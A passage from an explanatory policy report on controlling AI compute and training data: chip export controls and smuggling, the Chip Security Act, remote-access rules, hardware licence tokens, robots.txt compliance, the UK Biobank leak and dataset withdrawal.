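The shipments C4ADS traced on the first two routes were small. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that between July 2025 and January 2026, C4ADS tracked 56 chips worth $1.7 million that Chinese institutions had bought. C4ADS also found $13.4 million of chips that had travelled through other Asian countries from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS gets most of its funding from the US government, but much of its evidence comes from Chinese government records and trade data, which others can check.

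The larger estimates come from statistical models. Tavenner mentions one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, the equivalent of one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The 56 chips that C4ADS tracked cost about $30,000 each. At that price, 450,000 chips would cost $13.5 billion, a thousand times the value of the shipments C4ADS traced through other Asian countries. The models estimate how much smuggling investigators have missed, and Feldgoise points out that the result changes greatly depending on whether that share is half or 90 percent.

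Investigators can also hide tracking devices in chip shipments. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities did this with some shipments they considered risky. A device can reveal a smuggling route until someone finds it or separates it from the chips. Pings keep working after the chips are in a data centre, provided that the chips are online and no one else has their keys.

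### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been working on a legal requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, his version would have required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, which could include regular location checks through contact with a server. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

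The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, the committee supported it overwhelmingly, and the Senate added a companion version to its annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that in November the act's House sponsors, Democrat Bill Foster and Republican Bill Huizenga, were among those pushing for it to pass.

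Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the final defence bill. Eastland, who covered the negotiations, reported the next day that the bill's final text was still to come and that Congress had yet to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act looked likely to become law.

The chip industry opposed the act. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The former congressman who wrote the article also warns that export rules can drive customers away. In 1998 he voted for strict controls on American satellites, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that chip buyers will similarly turn to Chinese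 suppliers such as Huawei. This is a serious argument against broad sales restrictions, but a location check alone would probably drive away fewer customers than a sales ban.

It has become harder to argue that location checks may be infeasible. According to Βλαχάκης (2026), in *NVIDIA*, an article on the Greek site Techblog, Foster says NVIDIA told him privately that it could locate its AI chips. His account of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself, but on 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (specialised AI cloud companies) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can check where chips are. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA gave no starting date for the requirement.

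Fleet Intelligence probably works better for honest customers than for catching smugglers. CafeF, relying on The Register, says that the software collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the chip's built-in certificate and sends them to an NVIDIA verification server. But Korea JoongAng Daily quotes TechCrunch as saying that the software doesn't provide data directly to NVIDIA and "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". Either way, a smuggler in Shanghai has no reason to install it. The requirement to install it might still expose a cloud company that bought 1,000 chips and can show only 600.

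Some supporters of location checks think the Chip Security Act requires too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, objects among other things that the March 2026 version allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date could bring diverted chips back for the day or move other incriminating equipment out. The Commerce Department could fix this in its rules, since the act's wording does not stop it from ordering surprise visits.

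Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The May 2025 version of the act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require the first security mechanisms, and the later version gives it a year. The department would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the act became law in December 2026, the first requirement might not apply until December 2027 and the stronger ones until about December 2030. Some delay is reasonable for a system that needs servers in many countries, but NVIDIA's existing software suggests that the first requirement could apply sooner.

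The choice of method may matter more than the deadlines. Eastland writes that the act would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", but CSET judged that inventory tools are not secure enough. A company could therefore comply with a method that smugglers can defeat, unless the Commerce Department sets a higher standard. In *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, presents this flexibility as a strength and stresses that the act does not require a kill switch. The flexibility helps data centres with no outside connection, but they could use inspections, which CSET considers secure.

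The March 2026 version handles slow replies sensibly. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country, once they have had a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A chip that responds too slowly, or not at all, would need an explanation even if nobody had proved that it was in China. The same version permits but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory. CSET's proposal would need something like it, because nobody can report that a chip is in the wrong place without knowing where it should be.

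### Who is using the chip

A chip can stay in an approved data centre while someone in another country uses it over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would reply to a location check equally fast in both cases. To tell the two apart, officials would need the cloud company's customer records, and even those might list only a shell company.

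Location checks also reveal little when a government allows the export. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses the US decision to permit sales of the H200, an older and less powerful chip than the Blackwell, to China. A ping could confirm that a licensed H200 was in Shanghai, where it was supposed to be, but it couldn't show whether the buyer was using it for the licensed purpose.

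A trained model can sometimes reveal which type of chip produced it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* describes research by a group called UnemploymentLabs. Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers, dividing the work among the chip's processing units. NVIDIA's Hopper chips have 132 of these units, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. This division leaves a statistical pattern that remains detectable in the finished weights. The researchers repeated the process with the same chips and software and found patterns matching Blackwell chips in several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4. When they changed the number of units, the match disappeared.

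The researchers acknowledge that this does not show where the chips were, how the developers got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. The developers may have used smuggled chips in China or rented chips abroad, and Tom's Hardware believes renting was legal. US policy has begun to address rentals too. Eastland reports that a Commerce Department rule from November 2026 took a first step towards keeping Chinese companies off chip clusters that could train advanced models. To enforce it, officials will have to identify those clusters' customers, which they cannot do with a ping.

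## Withdrawing computing power after it has been granted

When a ping or an inspection reveals that the wrong company is using a chip, how much anyone can do depends on who physically holds it. A cloud provider keeps its chips in its own building and can cut a customer off within minutes. A government that has licensed an export can block the next shipment, but the chips already delivered keep working. Researchers have proposed selling chips that stop or slow down unless someone renews the chips' permission to run.

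### Closing a cloud account

If the hospital group rents its 64 chips instead of buying them, the provider can withdraw them without the group's cooperation. The provider shuts down the group's virtual machines, cancels its login keys and gives the chips to another customer.

The harder part is knowing whom to cut off. A provider knows who pays the bill and how many chips the account uses, but often doesn't know who owns the customer or whom the customer works for. Suppose a company in Singapore rents 2,000 chips and re-rents 800 of them to a firm with a Chinese parent. The provider sees one customer in Singapore. If it learns of the arrangement, it can ask the reseller to drop the firm, or it can close the whole account and cut off the reseller's other customers too. Either way, the firm can come back through another reseller. The firm could also set up four shell companies that rent 200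 chips each, so no single account looks large.

Until recently, US export rules hardly applied to this business. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from BIS that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. This was still a proposal a year later. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned chip suppliers that cloud companies' work training models for firms headquartered in China was a red flag for possible military or weapons use.

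BIS went much further with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give a company from China or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The data centre can be anywhere, and a company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. BIS calculates the units by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 or H200 chips.

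The rule also covers access through intermediaries, including customers who train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre won't provide information about its customer checks, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This gives suppliers a good reason to ask questions, but a shell company with a front man as its owner can still produce paperwork that looks legitimate.

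Part of the rule comes close to revocation. A data centre that begins serving a restricted company above the threshold needs a new authorisation, even if it installed the chips long ago. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That gives them until about 17 February 2027. But the data centre has to cut the customer off itself, and for foreign companies the US government relies mainly on the threat of future export restrictions. That threat is weaker against a company that already has all the chips it wants.

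The threshold leaves room for sizeable projects. BIS adds up the chips in one data centre, or in linked data centres that share work, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. That would be awkward for training a single model, which needs fast links between chips, but would suit running many copies of a finished one. Even 750 chips are enough for serious training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. At that rate, 750 chips would need about five months.

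BIS may also lack the legal authority for the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such services. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, writes that the House has passed that bill but that it is not yet law. Congress may instead settle the question through the AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills lawmakers wanted in the December 2026 defence package. The Korea Times reports that the White House added provisions to it on Chinese access through overseas data centres.

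### Revoking an export licence

A government that revokes an export licence can make the seller stop shipping. It can also refuse permission for spare parts, repairs and software updates where these need separate licences. These measures degrade a data centre slowly. If 5 percent of the hospital's chips failed each year and it could not replace them, about 55 of the 64 would still work after three years. The lack of updates might cause problems sooner, because new AI software often needs recent drivers, but the owner can keep running the old software.

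Refusing repairs has much less effect on AI chips than on the machines that make them. Those machines need regular maintenance by specialists, so refusing it can eventually stop production. Eastland reports that the Match Act, a companion bill on chipmaking equipment, would originally have stopped firms such as the Dutch company ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. Lawmakers softened the bill so that the firms would need US permission instead.

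As introduced, the U.S. House's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) and the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would both terminate every existing licence to export covered AI chips to companies from China and several other "countries of concern". Under the Senate version, until two weeks after Congress received a national AI strategy, the Commerce Department would have to refuse each new application within one business day. Later licences would need 30 days' notice to Congress and a certification that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" keep the buyer from helping the country's military or intelligence services. The House version would not require buyers to return or switch off chips they had already received.

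In early December 2026 it was still unclear whether the termination clause would become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved an amended version of the bill by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, and lawmakers circulated further revisions in November. According to Eastland, the bill went into the defence package with minimal changes, but the final text was not yet out. Accounts differ on how long the bill would block sales of Blackwell-class chips. Eastland gives at least 18 months, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the ban in the updated version as permanent.

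Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA later said it had halted H200 shipments. Using the clause to terminate the licences would therefore probably keep most of those chips out of China. If the companies had delivered them all in the spring, it would do almost nothing about them.

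The Commerce Department can also act against a particular company by adding it to the Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell to it. On 23 November it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major NVIDIA customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents had spent months investigating the company before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The listing restricts Megaspeed's future purchases, but any chips it already has still work.

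### Chips that need renewed permission

Two American studies from January 2024 proposed building the permission into the chip: CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, and RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales, Smith and colleagues. RAND called its scheme offline licensing. It resembles the leases a developer can put on its weights, but here the chip itself stops working, whatever software the owner wants to run.

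In a typical design, the manufacturer stores the licence issuer's public key in the chip, where the owner cannot replace it. When the owner needs more computing time, the chip generates a random number, and the issuer answers with a signed token:

$$T = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{issuer}}(id,\; n,\; B)$$

Here $id$ is the chip's identity, $n$ is the random number and $B$ is the budget of time or computation that the token grants. Including $id$ prevents the owner from using the token on another chip, and including $n$ prevents the owner from using it twice. The chip checks the signature and adds $B$ to a counter. This requires no internet connection, because an employee can carry the request and the token on a memory stick.

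The chip counts down as it works. The counter has to keep its value when the power goes off, and the owner must not be able to reset it, or one token would last forever. Memory that keeps data without power wears out as it is rewritten, so the chip can't update the counter constantly. If a memory cell survives 100,000 writes, updating it every second would wear it out in 28 hours, while updating it every hour would take more than 11 years. The chip should also deduct each hour before the hour starts. If it deducted afterwards, the owner could cut the power after 59 minutes and have nothing deducted.

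The choice of what to count affects when the permission ends. Suppose the issuer wants to give each of the hospital's chips 90 days, and the hospital uses them only half the time:

| The counter measures | Budget per chip | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | About 7.7 × 10²¹ (an H100 at full speed for 90 days) | After about 180 days |
| Hours switched on | 2,160 | After about 180 days, if the hospital switches off idle chips |
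| Calendar time | 90 days | After 90 days |

Only calendar time gives a firm end date, but it requires a clock that keeps running while the chip is off and that the owner can't turn back. With the other two, a customer who had saved up a year's worth of tokens could ignore a revocation for at least a year, so the issuer should send a new token only when the previous one has nearly run out.

A chip with no budget left could shut down, slow down, or lose its fast connections to other chips. Without those connections, training a large model would be hard, but the hospital could still run a small one. RAND's study also describes a permanent limit on connections, called a fixed set, in which each chip can exchange data at high speed only with a preassigned group of chips.

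### From designs to working chips

Manufacturers might be able to add licensing to some existing chips through a firmware update, as Petrie (2024) describes in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. The chip would have to verify that firmware is genuine, block rollbacks to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its data without power. Petrie writes that public documents suggest the H100 has all of these features, and that such chips could support licensing within a year. He acknowledges that someone with physical access could defeat the scheme, but repeating the attack on thousands of chips might be difficult and expensive.

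A later design is meant to make physical attacks harder. If only one circuit checks the token, an attacker needs to disable only that circuit. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through the chip, each of which checks for permission independently. The design would require a new chip, although the blocks use standard circuit components.

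*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. It adds a second processor, inside an enclosure that protects against tampering, to monitor how the AI chip is used. The design would be open source, and its rules could be updated after the chip is sold. The same hardware could therefore limit the size of a training run, control where a model runs, or help a developer prove a claim about its training without revealing the model. However, whoever controls the updates could also tighten the restrictions on chips that customers have already bought.

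These papers describe designs and report no tests on production AI chips. But some commercial products use similar methods. Intel On Demand lets customers pay to activate features already built into their server processors. NVIDIA's software for sharing a chip among several virtual machines reduces the performance of any virtual machine without a licence. Such products mostly serve ordinary businesses that have little reason to bypass the restrictions.

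In 2021, NVIDIA sold gaming cards that roughly halved their own speed when they detected Ethereum cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver without the restriction, and by 2022 miners had software that restored full speed on the restricted cards. The restriction did not use tokens, and a chip designed for export controls could be much better protected. But buyers of smuggled AI chips would have more money and a stronger motive than most miners.

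### The dispute over kill switches

A chip that stops when ordered to differs in an important technical way from one that stops when its permission runs out, although critics often call any mechanism that can disable a chip a kill switch. Someone who stole the key for sending stop orders could shut down thousands of chips in an afternoon. With the key for issuing permission tokens, a thief could give smugglers unlimited permission but could not cancel the permission that honest customers already had. An attacker could still stop the chips by blocking renewals for long enough, so the length of a token involves the same trade-off as the length of a lease.

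The main argument for such mechanisms is that they provide a remedy for smuggling. A location check may reveal that a shipment is missing, but the smuggler's customer can go on using the chips. If the chips needed a new token each month, the issuer could stop supplying it. This should also make smuggling less profitable. A $30,000 chip that works for three years costs about $830 per month of use, so a buyer who expected it to stop after a month should pay little more than that, unless he thought he could break the lock. In its study, RAND also saw a benefit for manufacturers, because a government might allow exports of restricted chips that it would otherwise ban.

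NVIDIA rejects the idea. CAIS Action Fund quotes its slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", the title of an August 2025 post by NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber. He argued that building such controls into chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He also pointed to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The government abandoned it after a public outcry.

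CAIS Action Fund replies that software for checking a chip's location cannot change how the chip performs. That is a good answer for location checks but not for licence tokens, which exist to change how the chip performs.

The security objection is serious, but some of the risk exists already. Chip makers have keys for signing firmware, and a thief with one could sign an update that disabled the chips. Owners can refuse to install a suspicious update, but if they refused to renew a token, they would lose the use of their chips.

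China's reaction shows that even talk of such controls can cause commercial trouble. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims by American experts that remote shutdown technology was mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20. It is hard to say how much the security concerns mattered, because China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips.

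In 2026 NVIDIA and AMD argued that overly broad export restrictions would encourage China to develop its own chips faster, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Licence tokens could have the same effect in any country that doubts it can rely on the issuer. The commercial case for tokens is therefore strongest for chips that the government would otherwise ban from export, because the manufacturer has no export sales of those chips to lose. Requiring tokens for every customer would be much harder to justify.

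The Chip Security Act avoids this dispute. As CAIS Action Fund quotes it, the act must not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would disable a chip outside an approved area.) The quoted words mean only that the act doesn't require such mechanisms, although the group describes them as a prohibition. NVIDIA could still build one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law. Under this act, officials could learn that a chip had gone to a forbidden country but have no way to disable it.

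### Models trained before the cut-off

Even a perfect off-switch stops only future computation. A customer that loses its chips in the fourth month of a five-month training run can continue from the last checkpoint on other chips and lose only a few hours of work. If the model is finished, the customer needs far fewer chips to run it than it needed for training. The hospital's model runs on about 16 chips, roughly 2 percent of the 750 that a Chinese company can rent without triggering BIS's rule.

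A cloud provider that closes an account can often block access to the customer's checkpoints too, because they are on its own storage. This helps only if the customer hasn't already downloaded a copy. A government that revokes an export licence can't do this, because the buyer's models are on the buyer's own disks.

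## Attaching permissions to training data

The hospital group has to let others use its patient records without losing control of them. It could attach a statement to the data, such as a licence, and rely on people to follow it. It could require applicants to register, sign a contract and wait for approval before they download anything. Or it could keep the records in a controlled environment, run outsiders' approved programs there, and release only results that it has checked.

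A statement enforces nothing by itself, although it may help the owner in a lawsuit. A gate controls who gets the first copy but not what happens to it afterwards. In a controlled environment, the user never has a copy, so the owner can revoke permission by refusing to run the user's next program.

### Crawler instructions and AI preferences

AI developers get much of their training data from crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk. Since 1994, website owners have given crawlers instructions in robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. A newspaper that wants to keep out GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, names it in the file and disallows every page. But the newspaper has to know the name of each crawler it wants to single out. The file also covers only fetching, so it has no standard way to let a crawler index an article for search but not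 train a model on it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is working on a vocabulary for such distinctions. The September 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), has three categories: training a generative model, giving the material to a generative model as input, and search. A publisher that allows search but not training would write "train-ai=n, search=y". If two statements about the same file conflict, the stricter one applies by default.

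The definitions leave gaps that an owner could easily miss. "Train-ai" covers only generative models, so a hospital that published X-ray images with "train-ai=n" would not be objecting to someone training a tumour detector on them. Allowing search also allows developers to train models that serve only the search application. If the publisher types the label with a capital letter, software treats all the preferences as unknown.

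Keller and Thomson write that preferences "are not a security mechanism", and their draft lets the recipient decide whether to follow them. The draft does not yet reflect a consensus of the working group, which is still deciding whether developers should pass the preferences on with a trained model. A companion draft on attaching preferences to web content has expired, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

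### Whether crawlers comply

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance at Duke University by changing the robots.txt file on one busy website every two weeks. The first version hardly restricted anything. The second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third limited most of them to one section of the site, and the fourth told most of them to fetch nothing. The table gives the share of each crawler's behaviour that complied. Under the fourth version, a crawler scored 100 percent if it fetched only the robots.txt file.

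| Crawler (operator) | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93.3% | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 84.1% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 39.8% | 0% | 2.8% |

Unlike Apple, ByteDance had not promised to obey robots.txt. Across all categories of bot, average compliance fell from 62 percent for the instruction to wait between requests to 26 percent for the full ban. In the full-ban test, 15 of 47 bots never fetched robots.txt, so they did not see the instructions.

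These results come from one site and rely on the names the crawlers gave. An impostor can use Applebot's name, so some of the violations may not be Apple's. However, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites an earlier study in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the instructions. A robots.txt ban therefore probably keeps out the best-known training crawlers, but a website owner can't rely on it to keep out the rest.

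TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26 percent of AI bot requests to its customers' sites bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share. Digiday reports a figure of 30 percent for the last quarter of that year. For the first half of 2026, PPC Land (2026) reports that roughly 15 percent of identified page-fetching agents in Europe reached pages that the site had disallowed. This lower figure doesn't show an improvement, because it covers only Europe and excludes training crawlers. TollBit helps websites charge AI bots, so it has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt doesn't work.

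### What happened at UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a charity, holds genome sequences, scans and health records from about 500,000 British volunteers. Researchers have to apply for access and sign a contract. Until late 2024, approved researchers could download the data to their own systems. In April 2026, three listings offering UK Biobank data appeared on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. According to Financial Express' *Medical data of half a million British volunteers put up for sale*, technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the data came from "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organisation".

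Biobank revoked three research institutions' access and took its research platform offline. Alibaba removed the listings, and the government said that nobody had bought the data. None of these steps deletes the copies the sellers already had.

The data did not include names or addresses, but The Whistler's *UK Biobank Breach Exposes 500,000 Records On Alibaba* reports that it included sex, month and year of birth, and socioeconomic status, which someone could match with other records to identify people. TechRadar's *Health data from UK Biobank spotted for sale in China* therefore seems too optimistic in saying that the lack of names and addresses meant there was no risk of follow-up attacks.

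Biobank planned an automated "airlock" to check files before they leave its platform, but did not expect it to be fully working until late 2026. In the meantime, it limited the size of exported files. The limit should stop anyone from exporting thousands of genomes, but it is less effective at stopping exports of compact records. At 50 bytes per person, basic details and a few diagnosis codes for all 500,000 volunteers would fit into 25 megabytes.

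Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from this case that oversight has to continue after researchers are approved and given access, and that an institution has to be accountable for what the audit logs record. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on 13 November that Biobank would reopen in phases, with closer checks on researchers and institutions and more active monitoring. Better vetting should reduce the number of dishonest applicants, but the airlock matters more if one is approved.

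### Datasets that stayed in use after withdrawal

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured how often researchers kept using public datasets after their owners withdrew them. They listed 54 datasets for recognising faces and people, and chose three popular ones. DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus, and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M both went offline in April 2019 after criticism over privacy and how others were using the data. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) was still available and had a longer history to study.

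The researchers collected papers that cited each dataset or one of its derivatives (here including altered datasets as well as models), took a sample, and recorded whether each paper had actually used the data:

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 | 152 |
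| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 | Not withdrawn |

The samples for the two withdrawn datasets covered about a fifth of the papers, so scaling up the 2020 figures gives an estimate of roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in the year after withdrawal. The true numbers are probably higher, because Peng and colleagues found derivatives missing from their original list.

MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two public archives. The researchers could not find the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still contained its images. The owners had also given users little reason to stop using the datasets. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", and a DukeMTMC creator apologized, but not through official channels.

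MS-Celeb-1M's restriction to non-commercial research often did not carry over to models either. Of the 21 code repositories that offered models trained on the dataset, 18 used licences permitting commercial use. A company that would hesitate to train on the photos could download a trained model instead. Peng and colleagues call their evidence on commercial use tentative because much of it comes from online discussions. They recommend that licences state explicitly what people may do with models trained on the data.

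Later evidence is mixed. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count, though part of the fall may come from a different search method. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that withdrawn datasets still turn up in peer-reviewed papers. It suggests displaying a clear notice where the dataset used to be, which would help researchers who don't know it was withdrawn.

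LAION-5B, a list of links to about five billion images with captions, shows how far a dataset can spread before anyone withdraws it. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the dataset's developers took it down in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, image generators with millions of users had been trained on parts of it. When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal, one of the dataset's creators answered that the website hosting the images was responsible.

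### Sending the program to the data

Keeping the data in one controlled environment avoids leftover copies. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Cansiz and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing a policy engine with a guardian. The policy engine checks a researcher's evidence, such as signatures from the data's owners or an attestation report, and issues a signed approval. The guardian holds the data and acts only on these approvals. Because the guardian doesn't interpret the rules, a hospital can change them without rebuilding the system that stores its records.

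In one of the paper's examples, a hospital may not let patient data leave its own computers, so researchers use federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and returns only the updated weights, which a central server combines. The policy requires at least one other hospital to participate and permits only training methods that the hospital considers safe enough. Software can check both conditions. Approved programs could also run inside a trusted execution environment, the protected hardware that developers use for weights. The approval would then specify that hardware, and the guardian would send the data only there.

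Checking what leaves the environment is difficult, because several harmless results can add up to a private record. Suppose a researcher asks for the average age of 100 patients and gets 50.0. She then asks about the same group without one patient and gets 49.8. The missing patient's age is

$$100 \times 50.0 - 99 \times 49.8 = 69.8$$

or about 70, allowing for rounding. Each average would probably pass a check by itself, so the system has to compare new requests with everything it has already released. It can also add a small amount of random noise to each answer, at some cost in accuracy.

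A trained model is a much harder result to check. If the hospital has 200,000 patients with 50 kilobytes of text each, the records take up 10 gigabytes, a hundredth of the model's size. A malicious training program could hide all of them in the weights, and an ordinary one may still make the model memorise some. Kassem and colleagues suggest attacking the model inside the environment first and refusing to release it if it reveals training records. It is safer to keep the model inside as well and only let outsiders send it questions.

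### The hospital's rule in ODRL

Kassem and colleagues list several languages for writing such policies, including ODRL, the W3C standard for permissions. A shortened version of the hospital group's rule for its patient records could look like this:

```json
{
  "@type": "Agreement",
  "uid": "hosp:policy-17",
  "profile": "hosp:profile",
  "assigner": "hosp:group",
  "assignee": "hosp:clinical-computing-team",
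  "target": "hosp:patient-records-2026",
  "permission": [{
    "action": "hosp:train",
    "constraint": [
      { "leftOperand": "systemDevice",
        "operator": "isPartOf",
        "rightOperand": "hosp:listed-64-chips" },
      { "leftOperand": "purpose",
        "operator": "eq",
        "rightOperand": "hosp:answer-clinical-questions" },
      { "leftOperand": "dateTime",
        "operator": "lt",
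        "rightOperand": { "@value": "2027-04-01",
                          "@type": "xsd:date" } },
      { "leftOperand": "hosp:attestation",
        "operator": "eq",
        "rightOperand": "hosp:approved-software" }
    ]
  }],
  "prohibition": [{ "action": "distribute" }]
}
```

The group's clinical computing team may train a model on the records until the end of 31 March 2027, using the 64 listed chips. ODRL's standard vocabulary has no action for training a model, so the hospital has to define "hosp:train" and its other terms in a separate profile. Software that doesn't support the profile can't apply the rule.

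| Part of the rule | What a machine can check | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Assignee | A signature made with the team's key | Whether someone borrowed the key |
| Target | The hash of the dataset | Whether the patients consented |
| Device and attestation | Signed hardware reports | Whether the approved software is safe |
| Date | The time, from a trustworthy clock | |
| Purpose | Whether the request declares the right purpose | Whether the declaration is true |
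| Ban on distribution | Exports from the controlled environment | Copies outside it |

A person has to judge the purpose for which data will be used. In the federated example, the researcher submits a project description, and a trusted third party decides whether the research is genuine and non-commercial. That works for a hospital with 20 applications a year but would be hard for a website that receives thousands of crawler requests a day.

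### Proving what a model was trained on

An owner may also want to know whether a developer trained a model only on data it had permission to use. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check this, called a proof of training data, in which the developer has to convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights.

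The developer first commits to its records, for instance by publishing hashes of the training data in order, the program, its settings and each checkpoint, so that it can't swap them later. It also commits to a random seed, the number that determines the model's random starting weights. Otherwise, it could secretly train on forbidden data, present the resulting weights as a random starting point, and then train honestly from there.

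The verifier can now pick a checkpoint, repeat the next segment of training on the declared data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. In symbols, the verifier accepts segment $i$ if

$$\lVert \mathrm{Train}(W_{i-1}, D_i) - W_i \rVert \le \tau$$

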